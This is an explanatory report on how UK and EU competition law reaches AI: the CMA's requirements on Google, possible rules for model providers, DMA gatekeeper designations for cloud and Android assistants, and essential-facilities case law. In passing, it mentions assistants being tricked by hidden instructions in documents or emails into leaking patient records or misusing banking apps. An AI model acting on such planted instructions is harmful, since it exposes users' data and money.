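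Many publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI. The CMA thought separate crawlers would work about as well as the new controls, but that the controls were more proportionate. Some publishers said they could not risk disappearing from the AI answers at the top of the page, and asked for rules on payment. The CMA promised to bring forward further work "if needed". It cannot yet use the final offer mechanism for publishers, because it did not base this requirement on the duty to trade on fair and reasonable terms.

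The requirement took effect on 3 December 2026, and Google has three more months to introduce page-level controls, according to the CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026). It is too early to tell whether many publishers will opt out or whether Google will pay more of them to stay in.

The CMA imposed two more requirements on Google on 17 June, according to Telecompaper's *CMA imposes new fair ranking, data portability requirements on Google Search*. Google must rank search results fairly, including in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and be able to demonstrate this to the CMA. It must also let people transfer their search data to authorised companies, such as rewards platforms. Google already offered a transfer tool in the UK voluntarily, according to the law firm Macfarlanes' *The CMA’s SMS investigations into Apple and Google*, so this requirement mostly stops Google from withdrawing the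 tool.

KGI (2026), a research institute at Georgetown University, argued that the January package would do little to open up distribution or give rival search engines the data they need. That criticism seems fair for the three requirements now in place, which help publishers and other businesses deal with Google but offer little to a company trying to build a better search engine or assistant.

### AI assistants on choice screens

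The fourth requirement could help such a company more. People would see a choice screen when they set up an Android phone or first open Chrome. Before it designated Google, the CMA (2025) had raised the possibility of including AI assistants. In response to the January proposal, OpenAI (2026) argued that ChatGPT works much like AI Overviews and AI Mode, which the CMA already counts as search. It also argued that the criteria for joining the screen were too vague. The revised proposal of 23 September would admit assistants that meet search, technical and security criteria.

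EconoTimes reports that users could skip the yearly reminders but not the first screen. That screen would show 12 providers. If more than 12 qualified, the five most popular would always appear and the other seven would be chosen at random from the rest. With 20 qualifying providers, each of the 15 outside the top five would have a 47% chance of appearing. Users could also look through the rest of the list.

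Google objects that assistants fall outside the search activity for which the CMA designated it, that they could push rival search engines off the screen, and that they could reduce traffic to publishers' websites. The first objection looks weak. The rule would govern how Google presents a choice of search provider, which is part of the designated activity, and the open choices objective does not require the alternatives to belong to the same activity.

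Google's concern that AI assistants could displace rival search engines is more convincing, and DuckDuckGo, which runs one, has a similar worry. For the first six months, the CMA would measure popularity by downloads from Google's app store. People also download ChatGPT to write emails and debug programs, so assistants could take the guaranteed places without being popular for search. DuckDuckGo says its selection rate in France tripled once it reached the top five. A measure based on searches would be fairer, but the CMA would first have to decide which questions to an assistant count as searches.

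OpenAI now supports the inclusion of assistants but objects to the way Google would choose them. Google would assess applicants every six months and report its decisions to the CMA, so OpenAI would have to ask its main competitor for a place. It wants clearer rules and prompt supervision by the CMA.

On 5 November the CMA was still considering the responses, and it expects to decide by the end of the year (Wraight, 2026, *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*). But even a well-designed screen could lose its importance, because someone who talks to their phone may never use the default search engine in Chrome. At a meeting described in the CMA's *Proposed User Choice CR roundtable summary*, a publisher asked what would happen as assistants moved from the browser to the device.

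### Rivals to Microsoft's Copilot

The Microsoft case raises a similar problem with workplace software. The CMA says more than 15 million people in the UK use Microsoft's business software commercially. It began the case by asking whether bundling, default settings and poor interoperability limit customers' choices. The October roadmap extends those questions to rivals of Copilot.

Suppose an accountant wants Anthropic's Claude to read a spreadsheet in Excel, check it against emails in Outlook and draft a letter in Word. If Microsoft's Copilot can move between these programs more easily than Claude, the accountant may choose Copilot even if Claude's answers are better. The permitted types of conduct requirement would let the CMA stop Microsoft from restricting interoperability, giving Copilot privileged access to customers' files or requiring customers to take Copilot with their office software.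 Microsoft could reply that giving an outside assistant access to a company's emails creates security risks, and the CMA would have to judge whether those risks could be reduced without shutting rivals out.

The CMA hasn't made any of these rules. It can impose conduct requirements on a company only after designating it, as Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business?* explains. It would then have to consult on the wording of each rule, so AI companies that hope to sell to Microsoft's customers may wait some time.

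### Four requirements for a model provider

If the CMA one day designated a company for selling access to frontier models, it might want the four requirements outlined below.

| Requirement | Possible rule | Closest permitted type |
|---|---|---|
| Fair access | Sell access on fair and reasonable terms, with no worse terms for customers that compete with the provider | Fair and reasonable terms; no discrimination |
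| Equal treatment | Offer each new model to outside applications on the same day, and with the same usage limits, as to the provider's own | No favouring of own products |
| Portable history | Let users transfer their conversations and saved preferences to another assistant | No restriction on using other companies' products |
| Notice of withdrawal | Give six months' notice and reasons before retiring a model | Explanations and notice before changes |

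Fair access fits the list easily but would be hard to apply. Suppose a developer spends $8 a year per user on running its model and another $8 on research and training. A price of $8 would contribute nothing towards its next model, while $16 would cover its costs but give investors no reward for the risk they took. The CMA would have to decide how much profit is fair in an industry where the leading companies are still losing money. The ban on discrimination would be easier to enforce, because the CMA could compare what the developer charges similar customers.

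The ban on favouring a company's own products seems well suited to requiring equal treatment. A start-up that sells a coding assistant built on the provider's model may also compete with the provider's own coding assistant. If the provider's version gets each new model a month early, the start-up loses customers through no fault of its own. The CMA could check release dates and usage limits fairly easily. Quality would be harder to police, since the provider may train its model on tasks from its own coding assistant, and the model may work better there as a result.

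The provider might say it releases models to its own users first to find faults. This could meet several of the five conditions for the exemption, because early testing benefits users and a short delay is unlikely to destroy competition. But the provider would also have to show that including some outside applications in the test wouldn't bring the same benefit, and in many cases it probably would.

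Portability does not appear on the list by name. The CMA would have to present it as a ban on making it harder to use other companies' products, or perhaps as a ban on restricting interoperability. Having to word the requirement as a ban is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. The CMA has already imposed portability on Google, and it justified Google's duty to build controls for publishers partly as a way of preventing Google from tying its AI to its search engine. It is less clear what the rule should cover. Old conversations are easy to export, but they may be less useful than the notes an assistant has made about how its user likes to work. Those notes would be worth including, since they are much of what makes switching hard. Some of the history will also contain other people's private information, so the CMA would need to set conditions for the companies receiving it.

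A requirement to give notice before retiring a model matches one of the permitted types almost word for word. The fit is less clear when a provider cuts off a single customer, because that may not count as a change to the activity. The CMA could cover those cases through the duties on fair terms and complaints. The notice requirement would also need an exception for emergencies. A rigid six-month rule would be dangerous, because a provider that discovers criminals are using its model to break into hospitals' computers should be able to withdraw access within minutes.

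### Could a conduct requirement make AI safer?

The trust and transparency objective is the most promising basis for a safety rule. A hospital choosing a model needs to know how often it invents facts, whether hidden instructions in a document can make it leak patients' records, and whether the provider changes it without warning. The CMA could require the provider to publish this information, because customers need it to make informed decisions. As a small precedent, Google must already explain publicly how it ensures and measures the factual accuracy of AI answers in its search engine.

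Such a rule could force a company to collect data as well as disclose it. For example, the publisher requirement makes Google produce figures on how people engage with content in its AI answers. By the same logic, the CMA could probably make a model provider measure and publish its models' error rates. It would have a weaker case for setting a maximum error rate, since an informed customer might reasonably accept more errors for a lower price.

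Conduct requirements probably couldn't include a duty to test for catastrophic risk. Their three objectives protect people as users of a service, but the victims of a catastrophe may never have used it. If a terrorist uses a model to help design a virus, clear terms and a free choice of assistant don't protect the people who fall ill. The CMA could argue that some customers want to know whether a model has this ability, and it might be able to make the provider publish the results of tests it has already run. But most customers don't need that information to choose a model for tasks like summarising emails, so their interests are a weak justification for requiring new and expensive tests.

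A cap on capability would be harder still to justify, because winning customers with a better product is ordinary competition and a cap would usually leave users with a worse service. The closest permitted type of requirement is a ban on using other activities to increase market power, and the CMA could argue that training a much stronger model does this. The CMA would also have to justify the cap by its effect on market power, which has little to do with how dangerous the model is.

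A pro-competition intervention could go somewhat further. If customers can't tell safe models from unsafe ones, providers have little reason to compete on safety, and the CMA might conclude that this lack of information distorts competition. It could then order the designated company to run a standard set of tests on its models. This argument is much stronger for harms that customers care about, such as leaked records, than for harm to strangers, which even a well-informed customer may be unwilling to pay to prevent. The order would also bind only the designated company, so a smaller developer with an equally dangerous model would not have to test it.

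Ministers could make regulations, with Parliament's approval, to widen the list of permitted types of conduct requirement, and might add a duty to test for severe risks. But they could not use this power to change the three objectives, so the CMA would still have to show that testing served the users of the designated service. Parliament would have to pass a new Act to give the CMA a duty to protect everyone else.

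## How far does the EU's Digital Markets Act reach into AI?

The CMA can designate a company for almost any digital activity, so it could in principle regulate the sale of access to frontier models directly. Under the Digital Markets Act, however, the European Commission can designate a company as a "gatekeeper" only for services on a fixed list, which doesn't include foundation models. The Act still affects AI because developers depend on some of the listed services, such as cloud computing and phone operating systems, to run their models and reach people.

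### How a company becomes a gatekeeper

The Act lists ten "core platform services": online intermediation (which includes app stores and marketplaces), search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising. Adding another requires new legislation. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament, the Council* (2026) counted seven gatekeepers in April 2026: Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Together they had 23 designated services, none of them a virtual assistant or a cloud service.

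A gatekeeper must meet three conditions. The Act presumes that a company meets them if its figures are high enough.

| Condition | Figures that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, with the same service in at least three member states |
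| A service that is an important gateway between businesses and end users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| An entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | Those user numbers in each of the last three financial years |

A company that reaches these figures must tell the Commission within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. The company can try to rebut the presumption. Microsoft succeeded for its search engine Bing in February 2024, but ByteDance failed for TikTok. ByteDance argued that TikTok was a challenger to Meta, which the EU's General Court rejected in July 2024, partly because TikTok had quickly grown to about half the size of Facebook and Instagram.

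The Commission can also designate a company that misses the thresholds. It must first investigate the market, which it aims to do within 12 months, and show that the company meets the three conditions. It considers factors such as the company's size, how hard it is to switch to a competitor, and whether the company is active at several levels of the supply chain. It used this route in April 2024 for iPadOS, the operating system on Apple's tablets.

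The Commission does not have to prove dominance on either route. This matters a lot for AI, where several strong developers compete and the CMA would struggle to show that any one of them has substantial market power.

Designated companies have six months to comply with a list of duties that is largely the same for all of them. For instance, they may not use business customers' private data to compete with those customers, and they must let people take their own data elsewhere. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches. The fines so far, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta in April 2025, have been much smaller.

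### Why the Commission left models off the list

The Commission must review the Act every three years, and it published its first review on 28 April 2026. Although it had asked the public specific questions about AI, it concluded that the Act "remains fit for purpose" and left the list of covered services and the criteria for designation unchanged. Its main reason was that the duties had applied to gatekeepers for only two years, which was too short a time to judge them. Tech Policy Press points out that this leaves generative AI without a category of its own for now.

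In the questions and answers on its *DMA Review* page, the European Commission explains how the Act's existing list of ten service categories can apply to AI. If an AI feature is an integral part of a designated service, the duties already cover it. The AI-written summaries in Google's search results look like an example. If the AI is a separate service, the Commission has to determine whether it fits one of the ten categories, and it plans to assess whether some AI services are virtual assistants. The problems it is watching include gatekeepers favouring their own AI and developers depending on a few cloud providers.

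The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, calls the review a missed opportunity on AI and cloud computing. Its criticism is fair on timing, because new duties could take years to apply. The Commission proposed the original Act in December 2020, and the first gatekeepers had to comply in March 2024, three years and three months later. If the Commission proposed a category for AI models in January 2027 and the process took as long, the duties would start in April 2030. A short amendment might pass faster, but several generations of models would still be released and replaced before it applied.

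However, adding models to the list would work badly, because the Act is about services that stand between businesses and their customers. A law firm that uses Claude to check contracts isn't using it to reach clients, and many of the duties, such as ranking rivals' products fairly, would have nothing to apply to. Some duties would fit well. For example, a start-up that sends all its users' requests to a competitor's model would benefit from the ban on using business customers' data to compete with them. A useful amendment would therefore need its own set of duties for models, which the Commission would have to work out.

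### Could the Commission designate ChatGPT?

The Commission could probably designate ChatGPT as a virtual assistant without changing the Act's list of core platform services. The Act defines a virtual assistant as software that handles requests or questions and, on that basis, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. Someone who asks ChatGPT to book a hotel is using it to reach another service, but someone who asks it about the French Revolution is not. ChatGPT fits the definition better as people give more tasks to AI agents.

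ChatGPT might also count as a search engine, since it can look things up across the web. OpenAI compared ChatGPT to Google's AI search features when it asked the CMA for a place on choice screens, and the Commission could cite that comparison as evidence.

The choice of category affects whether OpenAI meets the thresholds. Investors value the company at far more than the €75 billion threshold, and OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well over twice the 45 million required. The Act also sets a threshold of 10,000 business users in the EU, but counts them differently for each category. For a search engine, it counts businesses whose websites are in the index, and there are far more than 10,000 of those. For a virtual assistant, it counts developers who make an app or function available through the assistant.

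ChatGPT also can't meet the three-year rule as a search engine until the end of 2027, because it added web search only in late 2024 and the rule requires three full years above the threshold. The Commission doesn't have to wait, because it can open an investigation, as it did for iPadOS. It can also designate a company that does not yet have an entrenched position but foreseeably will soon. In that case it may impose only some of the duties, chosen to stop the company from entrenching itself unfairly. The CMA has no clear power to designate a company this early.

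OpenAI would presumably object that it is challenging Google and that extra duties would help the incumbent. The concern is reasonable, but ByteDance's defeat suggests that a large challenger can't rely on this argument. A limited designation seems sensible. A duty to let people take their data elsewhere would make it easier to switch assistants without burdening OpenAI much. Designation as a search engine would go further by also requiring OpenAI to share search data with rivals.

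Any of these designations would cover ChatGPT but not the model that powers it, so a start-up that buys access to the model through OpenAI's API would gain little. The Commission might try to treat the API as cloud computing, which the Act defines as access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources. But OpenAI would have a strong argument that customers who pay for a model's answers are not renting computers in the ordinary sense.

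### Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services

Cloud computing had been on the list from the start, but the Commission had designated nobody for it. This disappointed many respondents to the review, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's note *Digital Markets Act*. By then the Commission had begun to act, opening investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure on 18 November 2025 (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). In a third investigation, it is examining whether the Act's duties suit cloud computing. The Dutch competition authority joined the Commission's team for all three.

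AWS and Azure are the two largest cloud services in the EU, yet neither met the thresholds, probably partly because the thresholds suit consumer products. Tens of millions of Europeans use apps that run on AWS, but few have an account with it, so they are hard to count as its users.

On 25 June 2026, the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft its preliminary view that they should be gatekeepers for their cloud services. The Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) gives the reasons. Both companies were already gatekeepers for other services, which the Commission took as a sign of their impact on the internal market. Their capacity and investment seemed to have grown much faster than their competitors'. Customers found it expensive to leave, and both companies had led the market for many years.

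The Commission also found that AWS's and Azure's AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement", and that the two services kept a large share of the extra demand that AI created. For example, a bank that already stores its records on Azure and wants an AI model to analyse them could save time and trouble by choosing one that Azure sells. Each new model on Azure would then give the bank another reason to stay, even if a different company developed the model.

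The Commission's announcement gives no figures for this effect, and some evidence from the wider market suggests the opposite. Amazon has been losing worldwide cloud share, while Google and newcomers such as SpaceX have gained. AI seems to be creating openings for some new cloud companies while tying many existing customers more closely to their current providers. Those closer ties matter more to the Commission, because it was asking whether AWS and Azure had a durable position.

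Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission had drafted a decision. The final decision came slightly later than expected, on 8 December 2026, almost 13 months after the investigations opened. Novinky.cz's *Brusel označil nové gatekeepery. Amazon a Microsoft čekají přísnější pravidla* notes that this was the first time the Commission had applied the gatekeeper rules to cloud services. Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply, until June 2027.

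Amazon will appeal the decision, which its spokesperson called "wrong on the facts and the law", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU tightens competition rules for Amazon, Microsoft cloud services*. An appeal does not normally suspend the duties, so Amazon will have to prepare for June unless a court grants it temporary relief. Microsoft complained that the Commission was ignoring Google's growing power in cloud computing and might distort competition as a result.

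Microsoft's complaint deserves some sympathy. Google's share of worldwide cloud spending is three percentage points below Microsoft's. At the past year's pace, Google will overtake Microsoft within months of the new duties taking effect, and they won't apply to its cloud service. Shares in the EU may differ, and the Commission gave weight to how long AWS and Azure had been ahead. The Commission can investigate Google Cloud later, but if that investigation followed the AWS timetable, Google would have more than a year and a half before it had to comply.

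It is less clear how much the designation will achieve. Nieuws.nl's *Strengere EU-regels voor Amazon en Microsoft* (2026) reports that customers should find it easier to switch providers or to use several at once. AWS and Azure also must not impose disproportionate conditions on customers who want to end a contract. These duties should help ordinary businesses move their files and programs.

They offer less to a developer that needs thousands of AI chips. The Act's duty to give access on fair terms covers app stores, search engines and social networks, and its main interoperability duty covers operating systems and virtual assistants. Neither applies to cloud computing. The third investigation is supposed to deal with such gaps. According to Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act*, another law firm's note, the Commission could change the duties for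 cloud services through a delegated act, a measure it can adopt without a new law. The Commission's report on the investigation is due by May 2027, a month before AWS and Azure must comply with the existing duties.

### Rival assistants on Android

The Commission has reached further into AI through operating systems. Even with a good model, an assistant may not be as convenient as the one built into the phone unless it can wake when its user speaks, see what is on the screen and carry out tasks in other apps. The company that makes the operating system controls whether an assistant can do these things, and Google makes both Android and the Gemini assistant.

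Under the Act, a gatekeeper must give outside companies free and effective access to the same operating system features that its own services use. Much of that wording is open to dispute. On 27 January 2026 the Commission opened "specification proceedings", in which it tells a gatekeeper in detail how to comply without first accusing it of a breach. It opened a second set the same day about Google's search data.

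On 16 July 2026 the Commission decided that Google must open 11 Android features to rival AI assistants. This should mainly benefit developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have popular assistants but no phone operating system. Suppose someone reading a friend's message about dinner wants Claude to find a table and add the dinner to their calendar. If only Gemini can see the message and use the calendar, they will probably use Gemini, even if they prefer Claude for everything else.

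When the proceedings opened, Google objected that Android was already open and that further rules would harm privacy, security and innovation. The security concern is serious, because an assistant that can read a screen and press buttons in a banking app could do a lot of damage if a criminal tricked it with instructions hidden in an email.

But Gemini can be tricked too, so what matters is how much risk a rival adds. The Act lets Google take security measures if they are strictly necessary, proportionate and properly justified. Google could reasonably require users to give permission before an assistant reads their screen, and check that the assistant isn't malware. A safeguard that Gemini doesn't have to meet would be much harder to justify. Some extra risk will still remain, because more companies will hold sensitive powers over people's phones and criminals may target the least careful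 of them.

Some evidence supports the innovation concern. In 2024 Apple blamed the Act's interoperability rules when it held back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, from iPhones in the EU. European users got them in spring 2025, about five months after Americans. Google could likewise respond to the Android decision by launching new Gemini features later in Europe. Whether such delays are worth accepting depends on how many people switch to a rival assistant once it works properly on their phones.

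### How the EU and UK regimes compare

The Commission and the CMA both designate powerful companies in advance, but they do it in rather different ways.

| | EU gatekeeper rules | UK strategic market status |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed service, plus user and financial thresholds or an investigation | Substantial and entrenched market power and strategic significance in a digital activity, plus a turnover threshold |
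| Flexibility | Adding a new kind of service needs new legislation | The CMA defines the activity case by case |
| Speed | 45 working days above the thresholds, about a year below them, then six months to comply | Nine months to designate, then separate consultations on each rule |
| Obligations | Largely the same list for every gatekeeper | Rules tailored to each company |
| Reach over models | Only through a listed service | Direct, if the CMA can show market power in selling access |

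The EU process is faster than Britain's once a company clearly qualifies. A gatekeeper above the thresholds should have to comply about eight months after it notifies the Commission. Even AWS, which did not meet the thresholds, will have to comply less than 19 months after the Commission began investigating it. In Britain, the first conduct requirement took effect nearly 23 months after the Google search case opened.

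The DMA's duties do not guarantee compliance. By April 2026 the Commission had opened seven investigations into possible breaches, and four were unfinished, including cases against Google that dated from March 2024. The CMA spends more time on its rules before they take effect, but it can tailor them to specific problems. For example, it wrote a requirement about publishers' content in AI answers because publishers had complained about the issue. The Commission has had to apply duties designed mainly for consumer platforms to cloud computing, and is separately investigating whether they are suitable.

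The CMA could regulate access to frontier models directly, but OpenAI and Anthropic face too much competition for it to do so today. The Commission could designate ChatGPT despite that competition, because it can rely on the number of users, but it would then be regulating the assistant, with little say over who can buy access to the model.

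## When does competition law force a company to share what it controls?

The British and EU rules for designated companies were recently added to a much older law against abusing market power, which applies to any company with enough of that power. Under the older law's essential facilities doctrine, a company may in rare cases have to give rivals access to an input that they cannot do without and cannot reproduce. The classic examples are bridges, ports and telephone lines, but courts have also made companies share television listings and technical information about software.

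Even dominant companies can normally choose whom they deal with, so judges treat forced sharing as an exception. Judges disagree about how wide that exception should be. The US Supreme Court narrowed it in 2004 and 2009, while the EU's Court of Justice widened it for digital platforms in 2025.

### How American courts built the doctrine and narrowed it

In the early twentieth century, a group of railway companies controlled every practical way for trains to cross the Mississippi at St Louis. The group had bought both railway bridges, the main ferry company and much of the connecting track. In *Terminal Railroad* (1912), the Supreme Court let the group keep its property but ordered it to admit other railways as joint owners on fair terms, and to serve those that didn't join on terms as close to equal as possible. Later courts treated the case as the start of the "essential facility" doctrine,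 although the judges never used that phrase and the case involved competitors acting together rather than one company that had built a bridge for itself.

The usual American test comes from an appeals court's decision in *MCI v AT&T* (1983). MCI sold long-distance calls and needed connections to AT&T's local networks to reach its customers. The court asked whether a monopolist controlled the facility, whether a competitor was practically or reasonably unable to duplicate it, whether the monopolist had denied the competitor its use, and whether the monopolist could feasibly have provided it. MCI won on all four points, in part because a competitor could not reasonably have run a second set of wires to every American home, and AT&T had shown no technical or business reason for refusing the connections.

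Two years later, the Supreme Court upheld liability on a different ground in *Aspen Skiing*. One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen and a rival owned the fourth. They had sold a joint ticket for years before the larger company ended the arrangement and then refused to sell the rival its lift tickets even at full retail price. The rival's share of skiing at Aspen fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. The larger company had turned away sales and annoyed its own customers without a good business reason, so the jury could conclude that it was trying to weaken a competitor. The Court did not need to decide whether the mountains were an essential facility.

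The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Trinko* (2004). Telecoms law required Verizon to let other phone companies use parts of its network, and a customer of one of them claimed that Verizon was deliberately mishandling their orders. The Court held that this did not break antitrust law. It was wary of forced sharing because it can discourage both the monopolist and its rivals from investing, makes judges set prices and other terms, and brings competitors into negotiations where they might collude. The Court placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability and distinguished it because the ski company had abandoned a voluntary arrangement, whereas Verizon had never chosen to sell this kind of access. The Court also said it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine and did not need to accept or reject it, because the doctrine has no role where a regulator can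 already order access.

Under the US Supreme Court's *linkLine* decision (2009), a company with no duty to sell to its rivals can usually charge them what it likes. Suppose a phone company sells internet access to the public for £10 a month and charges competing sellers £9 to use its lines. A competitor that matches the £10 price and spends £2 per customer on billing and support loses £1 on every sale, even if it is as efficient as the phone company. This is a margin squeeze, which EU law can treat as an abuse. The Supreme Court held that it is not a separate offence, provided the retail price isn't itself illegally low.

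Lower courts in the United States still use the four-part test, but few plaintiffs win with it. A company runs the greatest risk when it ends a profitable arrangement for no apparent reason except to hurt a rival, and much less risk if it has never shared the input with anyone.

### What EU and UK law require

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which bans the abuse of a dominant position, covers refusals to share. In *Magill* (1995), three broadcasters in Ireland and the UK each published a weekly guide to their own programmes and used copyright to stop a small publisher from printing a guide to all of them, so viewers had to buy three magazines to plan their week. The Court of Justice found an abuse because the listings were an indispensable raw material, the refusal blocked a new product that consumers wanted, the broadcasters were keeping the whole market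 for weekly guides to themselves, and they had no justification.

*Bronner* (1998) gave the doctrine its standard European form. Mediaprint, whose newspapers had almost half of Austria's daily circulation, ran the country's only nationwide newspaper home-delivery service. The publisher of a much smaller paper offered to pay to use it, and Mediaprint refused. A note on LexBlog lists the three conditions the publisher had to meet: the service must be indispensable for competing, the refusal must be likely to eliminate all competition from the market, and there must be no objective justification. A service is indispensable if it has "no actual or potential substitute", according to the judgment as quoted by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025).

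The publisher could still sell papers through shops, kiosks and the post, which the Court counted as substitutes even if they were less convenient. The publisher would also have had to show that a second delivery network would be unprofitable even with a circulation like Mediaprint's, not just with its own smaller one. A start-up that can't afford its own version of an input therefore gets little help from *Bronner* if a large company could build one profitably.

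*IMS Health* (2004) shows how customers' habits can make something hard to replace. IMS reported sales of medicines in Germany by dividing the country into 1,860 areas, which it had designed with help from drug companies. These companies had organised their work around the areas, and a competitor struggled to sell data that used different boundaries. The Court of Justice said that the customers' role in the design and their cost of switching could help show that this system of areas was indispensable. Even then, a copyright owner would have to license it only if the competitor planned a new product with potential demand, refusing would exclude all competition from the market, and the owner had no justification for refusing. The Court left the German court to apply this test.

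The EU's General Court relaxed two of these conditions in *Microsoft* (2007). Makers of server software needed technical information to make their products work smoothly with Windows, which ran on more than 90% of PCs, and Microsoft refused to supply some of it. The court held that the Commission only had to show a threat to effective competition, not the disappearance of every competitor. It also accepted that a refusal could harm consumers by holding back technical development, even if no one could identify a particular product it had blocked. Microsoft argued that disclosure would weaken its incentive to innovate, but the court found the argument too vague.

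The UK's Competition Act 1998 also bans the abuse of dominance. It generally requires British courts and the CMA to stay consistent with EU judgments from before the end of 2020, which include these four. Courts and the CMA can depart from those judgments for certain reasons, such as differences between British and EU markets. They can take later EU judgments into account but are not bound by them. British cases also show that a facility doesn't need to be large. In *Burgess* (2005), the Competition Appeal Tribunal found that a funeral director in Hertfordshire had abused its dominant position by keeping a competitor out of its crematorium.

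### Platforms built for other companies

A digital platform is seldom indispensable in the *Bronner* sense, because its rivals can usually reach customers another way, even if a worse one. In February 2025 the Court of Justice decided that competition law can require some platforms to give access even if they are not indispensable.

The case concerned Android Auto, which shows a phone's apps on a car's screen. In 2018, Enel, an Italian energy company, launched JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging points, and asked Google to make it work with Android Auto. Google replied that it accepted outside apps only for media and messaging, though its own Google Maps and Waze also worked on Android Auto. It offered instead to add Enel's charging information to Google Maps. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million. Google appealed, arguing in part that Android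 Auto was not indispensable.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), a refusal can be abusive even if the app could manage without the platform. It is enough that the owner developed the platform "with a view to enabling third-party undertakings to use it" and that access would make the app more attractive to consumers. The reasoning is that *Bronner* was meant to protect investment by companies that build something for their own use, since they may be less willing to invest if they expect to have to share it. This concern does not apply to a platform built for others, because its owner has already planned for outside users and one more does not upset its business model.

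The authority must still show that the refusal could exclude, obstruct or delay a competing product, but not that it has done so. JuicePass and its competitors had continued to grow without Android Auto, but the Court pointed out that they might have grown faster with it. The authority also doesn't have to define the affected market precisely if that market is still developing. This could avoid a lot of argument in an AI case, where even the product may change during the investigation. But the authority needs tangible evidence, and doubts count in the company's favour, according to *Android Auto (C-233/23)* (Castillo de la Torre, 2025), which gives the personal view of a European Commission lawyer.

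A platform owner can justify refusing access if it would harm the platform's security or integrity, or if it is technically impossible. Google said it had no template for charging apps, meaning the standard software layout through which an outside app could run. The Court ruled that the lack of a template was not enough in itself to justify refusal. Unless one of the other justifications applies, the owner must develop a template within a reasonable time, and it can charge a fair fee. Italy's highest administrative court applied the ruling in October 2025 and largely confirmed the decision against Google, according to Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal has confirmed the AGCM's decision*. The Italian court rejected Google's security argument, partly because an internal document suggested that the exclusion was a policy choice.

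An older case also suggests that companies may struggle to justify excluding others on safety grounds. Hilti, a maker of nail guns, argued that it had to discourage customers from using competitors' nails because they were dangerous. The General Court held in 1991 that Britain had laws against dangerous products and authorities to enforce them, so a dominant company should not take on that role on its own initiative. After *Android Auto*, it is easier for a company to argue that access would endanger its platform than that it would endanger the public.

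The new rule's scope is less clear. *A Landmark Judgment in the Refusal to Deal Doctrine* points out that the first iPhone did not allow outside apps and that Amazon began as a shop without other sellers. If a platform's original purpose decides whether the rule applies, two platforms that work the same way today could face different duties. If opening up later is enough to trigger the duty, a company might stay closed, and developers would lose access they would otherwise have had. The article would limit the rule to digital platforms, and perhaps to the most dominant of them. Castillo de la Torre thinks critics exaggerate the change, because the courts had already declined to apply *Bronner* in many other cases.

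The Court ruled in *Lukoil* in December 2025 that *Bronner* still applies to some infrastructure. The case concerned fuel depots and pipelines that the Bulgarian state had built and later sold. Lukoil can rely on *Bronner*'s stricter test if it paid a competitive price for them and is free to decide who uses them. A company may therefore be able to claim *Bronner*'s protection for something it bought as well as something it built.

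Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) treat access restrictions separately from refusals to supply. They apply the indispensability test only to inputs that a company developed solely for its own use, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission publishes landmark guidelines on exclusionary abuses by dominant companies*. The guidelines have applied since October. They bind only the Commission, as the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse* explains, though national courts and authorities may follow them.

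### Does forced sharing do more good than harm?

The American antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp thinks courts should abandon the essential facilities doctrine. *Antitrust Law*, his treatise with Areeda, calls it harmful and unnecessary. A competitor with a right to use someone else's facility has less reason to build its own, so forced sharing can preserve the monopoly it was supposed to weaken. Customers may not gain much either, because unless the court sets the access fee, the owner can collect its monopoly profit through it.

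Judges can also misjudge how much profit an owner needs. Suppose a company invests £100 million in a project with a one in four chance of success. It needs to earn £400 million from a success to break even on average. By the time a rival sues, the court sees only a successful facility that cost £100 million. Limiting the owner's earnings to £150 million may look generous, but the average return on such a project would then be only £37.5 million. Companies that expected such a limit would stop making these investments.

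Setting a price for each customer is no easier. Say the phone company in the earlier example charges each customer £10 a month and spends £4 on its lines and £2 on billing and support, leaving £4. If a court lets competitors use the lines for £4 per customer, they can undercut the company, but they pay nothing towards the cost of building the network. If the fee is £8, the company makes £4 whether it serves the customer itself or loses them to a competitor. But an equally efficient competitor then has to charge at least £10 to cover its costs, so the customer saves nothing. The best fee is probably between the two, and a court would have to revise it whenever costs changed.

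Nikolas Guggenberger, a law professor, wants to revive the essential facilities doctrine. *Essential Platforms* (2021) argues that the doctrine suits digital platforms, whose power comes partly from network effects (each new user makes the service more valuable to the others). A newcomer with a better product may still fail because everyone's friends or customers are elsewhere. A second article that year, *The Essential Facilities Doctrine in the Digital Economy*, answers the usual objections about investment and the competence of courts. It argues that a monopolist nobody can challenge has less reason to innovate, and that refusing access can discourage companies that would have built on its platform.

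*A Landmark Judgment* accepts that innovation by a platform's users can outweigh the loss of innovation by its owner, but still expects forced sharing to reduce investment in new platforms. Setting a price for access is less of a problem when the owner already sells it to others, because a court can order the owner to offer a competitor the same terms. That won't help with an input the owner has never sold. Hovenkamp's *Antitrust and Platform Monopoly* (2021) does support interoperability, a form of sharing, as a remedy for some platforms that have broken the law, since it can increase competition without splitting up a network that is useful because it is large.

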